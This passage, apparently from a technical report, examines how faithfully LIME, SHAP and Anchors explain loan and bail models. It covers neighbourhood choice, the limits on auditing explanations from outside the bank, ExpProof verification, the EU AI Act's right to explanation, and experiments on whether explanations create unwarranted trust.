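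The default software measures distance differently, by counting the features on which a neighbour falls outside the target's quartile. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed this version. If the sample is large and the regression applies no shrinkage, their formula simplifies neatly for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

coefficient = average contribution in the target's quartile − average contribution in the other three quartiles

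The kernel width cancels out of this formula, so changing it cannot make a feature disappear from the explanation of such a model, although changing the bins still can. Suppose the debt ratio contributes 0, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.25 to an applicant's score, from the lowest quartile to the highest. An applicant in the top quartile gets a coefficient of −0.25 − (−0.05), or −0.20. For an applicant in the third quartile, the other three contributions average −0.10, the same as the applicant's own, so the coefficient is zero. The model uses the debt ratio in the same way for both people. A loan officer would probably not realise that the zero means only that the third quartile is no better or worse than the average of the others.

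The default width also gives distant neighbours substantial weight. It is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and the software divides the squared distance by twice the squared width. A neighbour that shares none of the applicant's quartiles therefore has about 41% of the weight of one that shares them all, and a typical neighbour, which shares a quarter of them, has about 51%. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the weights become redundant when the width is large. They also show that applicants in the same quartiles on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two nearly identical applicants on either side of a quartile boundary can get quite different ones.

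When features interact, the width matters again, and changing it can even reverse the stated direction of a feature's effect. For a smooth nonlinear model of wine quality, Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature whose coefficient was positive at some widths and negative at others. Poyiadzi and colleagues also saw a coefficient change from positive to negative when they shrank the neighbourhood around one target, using a neural network on the half-moons data. Agreement with the network improved as the coefficient changed, and then both levelled off. This is encouraging because the more local explanation scored higher, but someone who saw only the widest explanation would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

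### Neighbours on both sides of a jump

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, built a model for which several standard methods fail in different ways. Its output is 2x₂² if x₁ is above zero and −x₂² otherwise. They varied x₁'s distance from zero while holding x₂ at 2, so the output is 8 when x₁ is above zero and −4 otherwise.

One would expect x₁ to matter more for an input close to the jump, where a small change in x₁ would completely alter the output. LIME and SHAP gave x₁ the same importance at every distance from the jump on a given side, because both compared the target with samples from the whole population. To fix this, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference points that resemble the target. The importance of x₁ then shrinks as the target moves away from zero.

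Fitting a straight line to nearby samples didn't solve the problem either. When x₁ was between about −0.4 and 0, the line gave x₂ a positive effect, although raising x₂ lowers the output for every input on that side of the jump. Near x₂ = 2, the slope in x₂ is −4 on the target's side and +8 on the other. The line averages these slopes, so if a share q of the neighbours lies across the jump, the fitted slope is about 8q − 4(1 − q). When q exceeds a third, this is positive, which is the wrong sign for the target. A narrower neighbourhood would correct this unless the target is almost exactly at the jump.

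### Why no explanation suits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalised examples like these. They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and the usual version of SHAP, all approximate the black box near a target and differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. They then proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about learning algorithms.

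Every surrogate of the allowed type, such as a linear formula, has a largest error over all possible inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest errors. By the theorem, however well an explanation of this type fits one neighbourhood of the target, there is another neighbourhood of the same target where its largest error is at least d.

The proof starts from the input where the explanation is most wrong. The explanation's error there is at least d, because no surrogate of the allowed type has a smaller largest error. A new neighbourhood drawn evenly along the straight line from the target to that input contains the input, so the largest error in the neighbourhood is also at least d.

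Suppose a model outputs 1 for debt ratios below 40% and 0 otherwise. Any straight line must be off by at least 0.5 on one side of the cutoff, so d is 0.25 if error is the squared difference. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 20%, a constant output of 1 matches the model perfectly between 10% and 30%. The theorem guarantees that this explanation fails in some neighbourhood, and it does fail in any that reaches past 40%. But that is no reason to doubt the explanation between 10% and 30%.

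The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the single worst error, not the average that fidelity scores report, and the neighbourhood where the explanation fails may be much larger than anything a bank would call local. The theorem also has no consequences when the black box is itself simple enough to belong to the allowed type, since d is then zero. It does, however, rule out calling an explanation the best one without naming a neighbourhood.

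Han and colleagues' experiments matter more directly to people who compare methods, because the choice of test determined which methods did best. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, explained 100 of its predictions, and altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important. If an explanation is good, altering those features should barely change the output. When they set the features to zero, LIME, SHAP and three related methods did best. When they added random noise instead, two methods based on the network's slopes did best.

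*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) asks how much a user learns about a model from an explanation of one output. Common explanations are uninformative if the user assumes little or nothing about the model, but become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust. Likewise, in the debt example, the flat stretch between 10% and 30% doesn't show how the model behaves at 45% unless the user knows something about the model's shape. The paper also conjectures that only models that are already simple have useful local explanations at every data point. If this is right, complex models, which most need explaining, will have useless local explanations at some data points.

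### A good average can hide errors near the target

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Christopher Burger measured how much an average can hide. The black box was a neural network trained on the half-moons data. The 50 targets were points where the network was undecided, with probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each target, Burger drew 3,000 neighbours from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, fitted a logistic surrogate to them, and scored it on 4,500 new neighbours from the same distribution.

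The average squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the target. The overall figure is the average of the regional figures, weighted by each region's share of the samples.

| Distance from target | Share of samples | Squared disagreement | Contribution to the average | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.0047 | 0.258 |
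| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.0146 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.0342 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.0535 | 0.742 |

The contributions add up to 0.0535, which matches the measured figure apart from rounding. The samples closest to the target contribute less than a tenth of the total, even though their error is the largest. Doubling the surrogate's error on those samples would have raised the overall average only to about 0.058.

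The shares follow from geometry, since even a bell curve centred on the target puts few samples very close to it when there is more space farther out. The effect grows quickly with the number of features. A typical loan model has at least ten, and with ten features instead of two, the same curve would put fewer than two samples in a billion within 0.3 of the target.

Target-Model Skill, in the last column, compares the surrogate's error with that of a simpler reference:

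Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(surrogate, black box) / D(reference, black box)

D is the average squared difference over the evaluation inputs. Skill is scaled like R squared, with 0 for a surrogate that does no better than the reference. Burger's reference always outputs the black box's average probability over the fitting samples, so over the whole neighbourhood skill is practically the same as R squared. Close to the target, the surrogate removed only about a quarter of the reference's error. If a bank reported the overall 0.742, the figure would be accurate, but for a population made up mostly of people unlike the applicant.

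A reference also helps to expose scores that are high only because the black box hardly varies. The wrong-feature rule discussed earlier agreed with its black box on 95.6% of neighbours, but a rule that always output yes agreed on 97.7%. Against that reference, the wrong-feature rule's skill is below −0.9. Skill does not solve the problem of correlated features, however, because the wrong-feature rule would score a perfect 1 on neighbours where the wrong and right features never differ.

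Burger chose the targets near the network's decision boundary, where a smooth surrogate has the most difficulty. The gap may well be smaller or even reversed for clear-cut cases. However, a loan officer is most likely to read the explanations for borderline applicants.

### Impossible neighbours and unlikely ones

An artificial neighbour can be impossible, such as a person with a negative income, or unlikely, such as a teenage widower. Burger tested for both problems and found that a remedy for one had no effect on the other.

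Burger measured how often generated neighbours were impossible, using five numerical features from the Adult census data: age, years of education, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. When independent bell-curve noise was added to the values of 250 people, 72.9% of the resulting records broke a physical limit. Noise that preserved the correlations between the features did no better, at 73.2%. Drawing real records from the 150 most similar people produced no violations.

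Almost all of the violations were negative capital gains or losses. Most people in the data have neither, so both values are zero. Symmetrical noise makes a zero negative half the time, so if the noise is independent for the two features, at least one is negative 75% of the time. The measured rate is slightly lower because a few people have gains or losses. Preserving correlations does not prevent negative values, because a correlated bell curve still extends below zero.

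LIME's own sampler broke a physical limit in only 0.2% of its samples, but Burger tested it on different features: age, working hours and four categorical features, such as occupation and marital status. The test left out capital gains and losses. The sampler draws categories from those that occur in the data, so they are always valid. It centres ages and working hours on the population average, which is far above zero, and a negative age would have to fall about three standard deviations below that average. If Burger had included the capital columns, LIME's sampler would probably have produced many negative values too. The comparison therefore shows much more about which features are prone to impossible values than about which sampler is better.

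Few of LIME's samples contained physical violations, but many were still unrealistic. A separate check flagged 35.9% of the samples as unusually far from any real record, compared with 10.1% of real people's records that were not used to build the check. Nearly all the samples had fractional ages or hours, although a model might not treat an age of 37.4 very differently from 37.

Preserving the correlations between features does reduce the number of unlikely neighbours. In the breast cancer data, the average radius and perimeter of a tumour's cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise produced unusual combinations of the two in 66.4% of samples, and correlated noise in 11.7%. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the rates were 7.5% with independent noise and 7.3% with correlated noise.

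Neither kind of neighbour automatically makes a surrogate inaccurate, and someone testing how a model handles strange inputs may need such neighbours. The risk for the loan officer is that the surrogate used much of its limited complexity to match how the model treats people who will never apply.

### Different reasons with the same fidelity

In the last experiment, Burger kept the model, the 250 people and the fitting procedure fixed and changed only the sampling. The model was a random forest trained on the six mixed features from the Adult data. For each person, the reference explanation used 1,500 samples drawn from the 150 most similar training records. One variant only redrew the samples. Three others shuffled the numerical columns, the categorical columns or all columns of the reference samples, which kept every value but broke the relationships between features. The last used LIME's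 own sampler. Burger scored all the surrogates on the 50 most similar real people outside the forest's training data.

| Neighbours | Top-ranked feature changed | Change in coefficients | Squared disagreement | Error at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records (reference) | – | – | 0.0064 | 0.043 |
| Same method, redrawn | 8.0% | 0.019 | 0.0064 | 0.044 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.052 | 0.0064 | 0.034 |
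| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.048 | 0.0066 | 0.034 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.060 | 0.0066 | 0.034 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.247 | 0.0172 | 0.089 |

Redrawing the samples changed the main reason in the explanation for one person in twelve, with no change in fidelity, so this much instability comes from chance alone. Shuffling changed the main reason for one person in five or six, roughly twice as many, with almost no change in fidelity. The surrogates even came closer to the forest's output at the target after shuffling.

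Some of these changes may be trivial. When the two largest coefficients are nearly equal, a tiny shift can swap their order, but an officer who reads both still gets nearly the same information. However, the coefficients changed about two and a half to three times as much after shuffling as after a redraw, which suggests that such swaps were not the only changes. The experiment also doesn't show which explanation was right. A linear formula cannot reproduce a forest's thresholds and interactions, so each version may correctly describe a different part of the forest's behaviour.

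LIME's own sampler changed the top feature for nine in ten people, and its fidelity was also worse. Several differences from the reference could explain this, alone or together. LIME's sampler draws each column independently. It also differs in where it centres the samples, how widely it spreads them, and which values can occur, because it draws on the whole population rather than the 150 most similar people.

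Shuffling all the columns makes the features independent and changes nothing else. It had a much smaller effect, so independence alone cannot account for most of the difference. Independence might still have a larger effect when the values come from the whole population, because the combinations are then stranger. One could separate the causes by drawing complete real records from the whole population, which would change the centre and the spread but keep the relationships between features.

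The fidelity test was also harder for LIME. The 50 people used for scoring resemble the records used to fit the other surrogates, while LIME's surrogate was fitted to a much broader population. The test is fair for an officer who cares about similar applicants, but the ranking might have been different on LIME's own samples.

### Different neighbourhoods for different questions

Defenders of surrogate explanations can reply that much of this disagreement is harmless, because two explanations with different neighbourhoods describe the model's behaviour on different sets of inputs and can both be right. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe a case in which an output is higher than the population average but lower than the output for any similar input. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, while the average is 45% for all applicants and 75% for similar ones. SHAP's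 contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average of the comparison group, so the applicant's features add a total of 15 percentage points when compared with all applicants and subtract 15 when compared with similar ones.

A regulator might need an explanation that compares a refused applicant with everyone, while the applicant might need one that compares them with similar people, and neither has any reason to want the other's explanation.

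This is a good reply when someone chose the neighbourhood to suit a question, but that seems to be rare in practice. Poyiadzi and colleagues compared how six methods choose and weight their neighbours, and complain that nobody can trace the resulting explanations to a particular need. For one person in the Adult data, LIME and SHAP gave conflicting explanations at their standard settings, and a practitioner would have had no way to decide between them. LIME's default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and few loan officers could say which question that width suits.

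The reply also doesn't cover cases where the question stays the same. The redrawn samples in Burger's experiment came from the same 150 records by the same procedure, yet the main reason changed for 8% of people. More samples would reduce that figure. For the shuffled samples, the officer would have to decide whether to ask about people who exist or about changing one feature at a time, and that decision could determine which reason goes into the letter.

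### What to report along with the score

A bank that reports a fidelity score should state where the software centred the evaluation samples, how widely it spread them, whether it weighted them, and whether they were real records. If the fitting samples were different, the bank should describe them too.

Burger recommends separate figures for the score measured near the target, how many samples break known limits, and how much the explanation changes when the sampling does. Combining them into one number would require judging which problem matters most, and that depends on the use. Any score that doesn't already include a reference, such as the constant guess, should be reported with one.

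Anwar and colleagues reject scores computed on perturbations, because the perturbations may not resemble the data and the size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary. They measure only the difference between the surrogate and the black box at the target. This avoids the choice of neighbours but discards most of the information, so a surrogate that ignored every feature and always returned the black box's output for the target would score perfectly.

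Varying the width is more informative. Poyiadzi and colleagues plot the coefficients and the score over a range of widths. At each width, they fit 500 surrogates, each to a different sample of 200 neighbours, to show how much the results vary by chance. If a coefficient keeps its sign and rough size over a wide range, the exact width hardly matters. If it changes sign, the user has to decide which width is relevant before giving the coefficient as a reason.

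For the officer's case, a usable report might give the surrogate's R squared as 0.95 on 2,000 fresh samples drawn from the 150 past applicants most similar to the current one, and its error on the current applicant as 0.02. It might add that the debt ratio remained the main reason in 48 of 50 redraws and at every neighbourhood width from half to twice the one used. Software that can query the model could produce all these figures automatically, though it would need more queries.

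## Whether people without access to the model can verify a fidelity claim

The bank would run that software itself. It owns the model, chooses the neighbours and writes the refusal letter, while the applicant sees only one decision and one explanation. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank has an incentive to send an explanation nobody can contest, because an applicant could use an accurate one to prove discrimination in court. Without inventing anything, the bank can try several combinations of LIME's kernel width, number of samples and random seed, and send the result it likes best. It could also generate the explanation from a different model than the one that made the decision, and nobody outside the bank would notice, since companies tend to keep such models confidential.

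Honest banks have a problem here too, because a dishonest one can print the same 0.95.

### An auditor who sees only cases

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how much outsiders could find out by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. Their auditor, which could be a regulator or a group of applicants, gets a random sample of real cases, the model's decision on each, and the explanation given for it. The auditor cannot query the model on any other input.

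They treat an explanation as a region R around the applicant plus a simple rule g that should reproduce the model's decisions throughout that region. With Anchors, the region is a box such as "income of at least 65,000 and debt ratio of at most 30%", and g gives everyone in the box the same decision. With a linear explanation, the region is a ball around the applicant, and g approves everyone on one side of a flat boundary. Two quantities describe such an explanation:

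local loss = share of the real cases in R on which g and the model disagree

local mass = share of all real cases that fall in R

Local loss is 1 minus label agreement, measured on the real people in the region. It means little without the local mass, since a region containing only the applicant has a local loss of zero.

The auditor picks a threshold γ, say 10%, and estimates the share of explanations with a local loss of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this share to the average loss, which can be the same whether a few explanations are terrible or many are mediocre.

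Under this scheme, an auditor can't check LIME's coefficients until the bank specifies the region where they apply, because LIME doesn't provide one. The scheme doesn't work for SHAP at all, because it is unclear which region or local rule SHAP's contributions would correspond to.

### Why small regions need so many cases

An auditor who has records of past decisions but no access to the model can test an explanation only against other people in those records who fall in the region it covers. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 cases and the region covers one applicant in 100,000. On average, the records will contain 0.1 other people from the region, and there is about a 90% chance that they contain none. If they contain none, any rule that gets the applicant's own decision right is consistent with the auditor's data, whether the bank computed the rule carefully or made it up.

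One other person is not enough to verify a fidelity claim either. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, about 740 people are enough to estimate a local loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

| Local mass | Cases needed to expect one other person in the region | Cases needed to expect 740 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7,400 |
| 1% | 100 | 74,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 7.4 million |
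| One in a million | 1 million | 740 million |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that splits the sample in two and tests the explanations from one part on the cases in the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of cases it needs is at most proportional to

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

Here λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation, ε₁ is the slack allowed in the threshold, and ε₂ is the slack allowed in the estimated share. The first term arises when estimating any share from a sample. The second arises because the sample must include enough people from the smallest region.

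They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Take any auditor, any data with a continuous feature, and any sufficiently small λ. Some model and some set of box-shaped explanations will give that auditor a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if it sees no more than

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases, where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε the exponent is close to 1, so the requirement grows roughly as one over the local mass. The proof uses c₁ = 8. At a tolerance of 0.01, shrinking the regions a thousandfold therefore multiplies the lower bound by about 575. Because c₀ is very small, the formula is a better guide to this growth than to the number of cases a real audit would need.

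Pooling evidence from many regions does not solve this problem when each region contains too few cases. Suppose every explanation from bank A is wrong for 20% of the people in its region, while half of bank B's explanations are wrong for 40% and the rest are always right. If the auditor finds exactly one other person in each region, it sees a failure rate of 20% at both banks. But if an explanation counts as bad when it is wrong for more than 30% of its region, none of A's explanations are bad and half of B's are. Two other people per region would be enough to tell these banks apart, because both people would contradict the explanation 4% of the time at A and 8% at B. The proof of the lower bound uses harder pairs of situations, which look identical until regions contain on the order of 1/ε cases.

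Pooling does work for estimating the average local loss, which takes much less data. If every region has a local mass of one in a million, 50,000 cases will contain about 2,500 instances of one person falling in another's region. That is enough for a fair estimate of the average, although only about 5% of the applicants will have anyone else in their region. A consumer group might therefore establish that a bank's explanations are mostly accurate without being able to verify the explanation in any particular letter.

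The bounds also depend on the smallest region, so a single applicant with a very small region can make the whole audit look infeasible. A practical auditor would mark that applicant's explanation as unverified and report on the others.

### Three spheres and a flat boundary

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which an explanation must have such a small region to be accurate. The data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, a third on each, with radii slightly below 1, exactly 1 and slightly above 1. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. The paper proves that if a point on the outer sphere is explained by a ball and a flat boundary, the explanation has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d).

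With 20 features, 3^(−19) is about 0.86 in a billion, so if the data covered all eight billion people alive, at most about seven would fall in the region.

The reason is that each point on the middle sphere lies directly below a point on the outer sphere that receives the opposite decision. A flat boundary can classify both correctly only if it passes between them. With 20 features, the gap between them is about 0.0000007. A ball with a local mass above 3^(−19) must include a cap of the spheres that extends at least 20 degrees from the cap's centre, since a smaller cap covers too little of the surface. Over such a cap, the surface curves away from flat by about 0.06, more than 80,000 times the gap. The boundary therefore passes between very few of the pairs and misclassifies at least one point in each of the others. It can hardly do better than approving everyone in the ball, which is wrong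 for about a third of them.

(The published proof uses caps of 60 degrees and understates their size. In three dimensions such a cap covers a quarter of the sphere, while the proof needs it to cover at most a ninth. The argument with 20-degree caps avoids this and supports the same conclusion.)

The example proves much less about loan applications. The model's decision flips twice within a millionth of the radius, which few banks would want. Real features are correlated, so 20 columns rarely vary in 20 independent ways. The theorem also covers only one type of explanation, and a rule based on distance from the centre would describe this model exactly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of images have similarly tiny regions, because a map of the important pixels in one picture would fit almost no other. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They accept that Anchors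 can give auditable explanations for tables with few features.

Census data support that concession. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) used Anchors to explain the predictions of a model trained on the Adult dataset. One of the resulting rules had three conditions, on education, capital gains and a census weighting variable. Of the 1,690 test records that met all three, the model gave 1,655 the same prediction as the person whose prediction the rule explained. An outsider with those records and the model's predictions for them could check the rule's 98% precision without querying the model.

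### Counting repeated explanations

Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measures for this kind of check. Consistency is how often people given the same explanation receive the same decision. Sufficiency is how often the people an explanation applies to receive the same decision as the person who was given it, even if their own explanations were different. In the census example, 53 people received that three-condition rule as their explanation, but it applied to all 1,690. For Anchors, sufficiency is the average precision, so 1 minus sufficiency resembles the relevance error discussed earlier, but is measured on real people instead of randomly flipped inputs.

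To estimate either measure, the auditor takes each person in the sample, finds the others who match, and computes the share of them with the same decision. A person with no match counts as zero, so a low score can mean that the explanations are bad or just that the auditor has too few cases.

The number of samples needed grows with the number of different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this using decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true value of both measures was 1. The estimate was accurate with very few samples for a tree with 64 possible explanations, but it took 4,300 samples to reach even 0.9 for a tree with 2,048.

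If every explanation is unique, no sample is large enough to estimate an explainer's consistency or sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can give identical explanations on every finite sample even though both measures are 1 for one explainer and 0.5 for the other. They encountered the same problem when they explained the classification of film reviews by highlighting every word. Both measures should have been 1, but the estimates were 0 because no two reviews matched.

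Numerical explanations are nearly always unique, since two applicants are unlikely to get exactly the same coefficients. On the Adult data, the estimated consistency of SHAP was 0.02, but it rose to 0.95 when Dasgupta and colleagues rounded the contributions to one decimal place. On a chess dataset the same rounding left it at 0, so an auditor has to find a suitable rounding for each dataset.

Even high consistency is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. SHAP's contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a fixed baseline, so two people with identical contributions must get the same output. Consistency is therefore perfect whether or not the contributions describe the model's reasons well.

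### Follow-up work on what outsiders can learn

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, studied when a random sample is enough to learn the average decision in each person's neighbourhood. Their result applies to auditing any explanation that gives one decision for a whole region, as Anchors does. Learning is possible exactly when there is a limit on the size of two kinds of group, both made up of people who lie outside one another's neighbourhoods. In the first kind, a model of the given type could label the members in every possible way. In the second, each member has a neighbour with the opposite decision. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the largest sizes these groups can reach. Many small, separate regions make the groups large, which supports the earlier negative result.

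They also found that it can be impossible to learn the average decision in a neighbourhood, even for someone who knows the model completely. The average depends on who is in the neighbourhood, and an auditor can't work that out from the model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (November 2026 version) reaches a more pessimistic result about what someone could learn from an explanation known to be correct. It counts an explanation as informative only if it can rule out some pattern of decisions on a random sample of other people that the original prediction left open. A rule with 98% precision fails this test if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because for any set of decisions on a thousand other applicants, some deep tree makes exactly those decisions and still gives the rule 98% precision. More such rules don't help, provided their regions don't overlap.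 A rule with 100% precision passes because it fixes the decision throughout its region.

This standard is very strict because it demands certainty. With a precision of 98%, a randomly chosen person who satisfies the rule will still almost certainly get the same decision, and most applicants would find that informative. The paper leaves such probabilistic reasoning to future work. An outsider who was told that the model is simple could learn more, but would have to take that on trust.

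### What an auditor with free queries could establish

The lower bound no longer applies if the auditor can query the model, because the auditor can then create as many neighbours as needed instead of waiting for real people to turn up in the region. About 740 queries would estimate the agreement in any region to within 5 percentage points, however small its local mass. The number of queries needed in practice is modest, since Koriche and colleagues found that about 1,000 neighbours were enough for their explanations on the Adult data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also conclude that the only way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model.

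An auditor who can query the model freely should also test the explanation on records of real applicants, because a model can be built to behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones. A very small region may contain no such records. The auditor could then confirm that the surrogate matches the model on the generated inputs, but not that it does so for the kind of people who would actually fall in that region.

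*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a question about a model as answerable by queries if the answer must be the same for any two models that give the same output on every possible input. Fidelity on a stated distribution meets this condition, and so does the question of whether changing one feature alone ever changes the decision. To investigate the second question, an auditor could query the model on 300 random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in at least 1% of such pairs, the auditor has at least a 95% chance of finding an example.

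Explanations can reduce the auditor's work if the auditor knows the type of model. For a linear classifier, one query is enough if the reply includes the nearest input with the opposite decision. The shortest path to that input is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so any feature that is the same in both inputs has no weight in the model. But in the worst case, Anchors explanations that follow the rules of the audit give the auditor no more information than the predictions do.

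If two models compute the same outputs in different ways, no number of queries can tell them apart. Queries can therefore show that the debt ratio affects the decision, but not how the model represents debt internally or why the developers built it that way.

All of this assumes that the bank answers the auditor with the model it uses on customers. Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof for cases where nobody can assume that. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The applicant then sends the application and a random number. The software combines this number with one that the bank has already committed to, and uses the result to generate LIME's perturbations, so the bank cannot choose them. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant verify, without learning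 the weights, that the committed model produced both.

Tests of the system used neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and each explanation used 300 neighbours. Producing the proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. These networks are tiny, and a larger one would need more computation because the proof has to cover the model's output on every neighbour.

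The proof would stop a bank from swapping models or altering coefficients. It would not show that LIME's explanation matches the model well, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could still train its model to produce innocent-looking explanations of biased decisions. The same technique could probably also certify a fidelity score on a stated distribution. An applicant would then know that the reported 0.95 was correct, but it would have the same limits as any other fidelity score.

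### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people the right to obtain, from an organisation that makes a decision about them, "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

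This wording doesn't require a fidelity score, a statement of where the explanation applies, or access to the model for anyone who wants to check the explanation. A bank could send an applicant a readable list of reasons without giving them any way to test those reasons.

It is also uncertain when the right takes effect for loan applicants. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But the law firm Cobalt reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date for those in Annex III, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The final text replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 covers only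 high-risk systems, so applicants may have to wait until the extended deadlines to rely on it.

Even when the right applies, it may not be enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish people who accept a decision and want to know what to change from people who think it is wrong and want it reversed. An applicant who wants a decision reversed might need to know how the bank treated others with the same debt ratio, but Article 86 does not oblige the bank to disclose those applicants' records.

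## Whether high-fidelity explanations help people decide well

An applicant who contests a refusal will often deal first with the loan officer, who can overrule the model. A good explanation might help the officer see when to do so, as the snow in the background did for students in the wolf study. It might also just make the officer more comfortable with whatever the model recommends. Researchers have run many experiments on how explanations affect people, but few varied fidelity, and fewer still measured whether decisions improved.

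### Trust that people feel and trust that is warranted

People can feel sure of a model without having good grounds to follow it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measures whether people's trust is warranted by comparing their answers before and after an AI system makes a suggestion. Trust is warranted when someone with a wrong answer switches to a correct suggestion. Someone who switches to an incorrect suggestion overtrusts the system, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite a correct suggestion undertrusts it. The same kind of explanation can mislead some readers much more than others. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw explanations in words switched to incorrect suggestions 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% among people with experience.

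Asking people how much they trust a model cannot reveal this difference. Researchers have to measure what people can do with the explanation. The three common tests are to ask people to predict the model's output for a new case, check whether they notice the model's mistakes, or count how many final decisions are correct. Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on the others. For example, a loan officer may learn to predict that the model will refuse everyone who recently changed jobs, but still send all of those refusals, including any that are wrong.

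### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, which produced the two explanations that hid a model's use of race and gender, also tested whether people felt they could trust the model. The study first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use or leave out. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and missed court dates. The model used race and gender and ignored the other two. Later, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, shown with that explanation's fidelity, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

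| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

The students' written reasons show that they mostly looked for race and gender. When an explanation included these features, the students rejected the model about as often as those who had read the model itself. When the explanation left them out, most students accepted a model they would probably have rejected if they had seen how it worked. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent this.

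The groups had only about ten students each, so 9.1% is presumably one student out of eleven. If 70% is seven out of ten, a gap as large as the one between 9.1% and 70% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to one or two people.

The study also addressed a different question from the loan officer's. It measured fidelity globally, not locally. The students judged whether to deploy a model, and nobody measured whether they would have made better bail decisions with it. The study is good evidence that a high-fidelity explanation can create unwarranted trust in a model, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary LIME explanations do so.

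In a follow-up, six other students could explore several explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, since the students could look for the problem themselves. But with only six students, the result is compatible with a true rate of trust from under 1% to about 64%.

### When people can read the whole model

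In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) came very close to testing whether a perfect explanation would remove these problems. They ran four experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula that used either two features or eight. Some could read the formula, while others saw only its inputs and its prediction. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

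The model's formula is an explanation with perfect fidelity, and it names exactly the features the model uses. If reading it doesn't help people decide well, inaccuracy cannot be the reason.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could read the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output, but they didn't make better use of its predictions. For ordinary apartments, everyone would have been more accurate, on average, by adopting the model's price. People who could read the formula departed from that price by about as much as people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, even though they reported slightly more confidence in it.

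People who could read the model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. These people could have worked this out from the formula, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not read it. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

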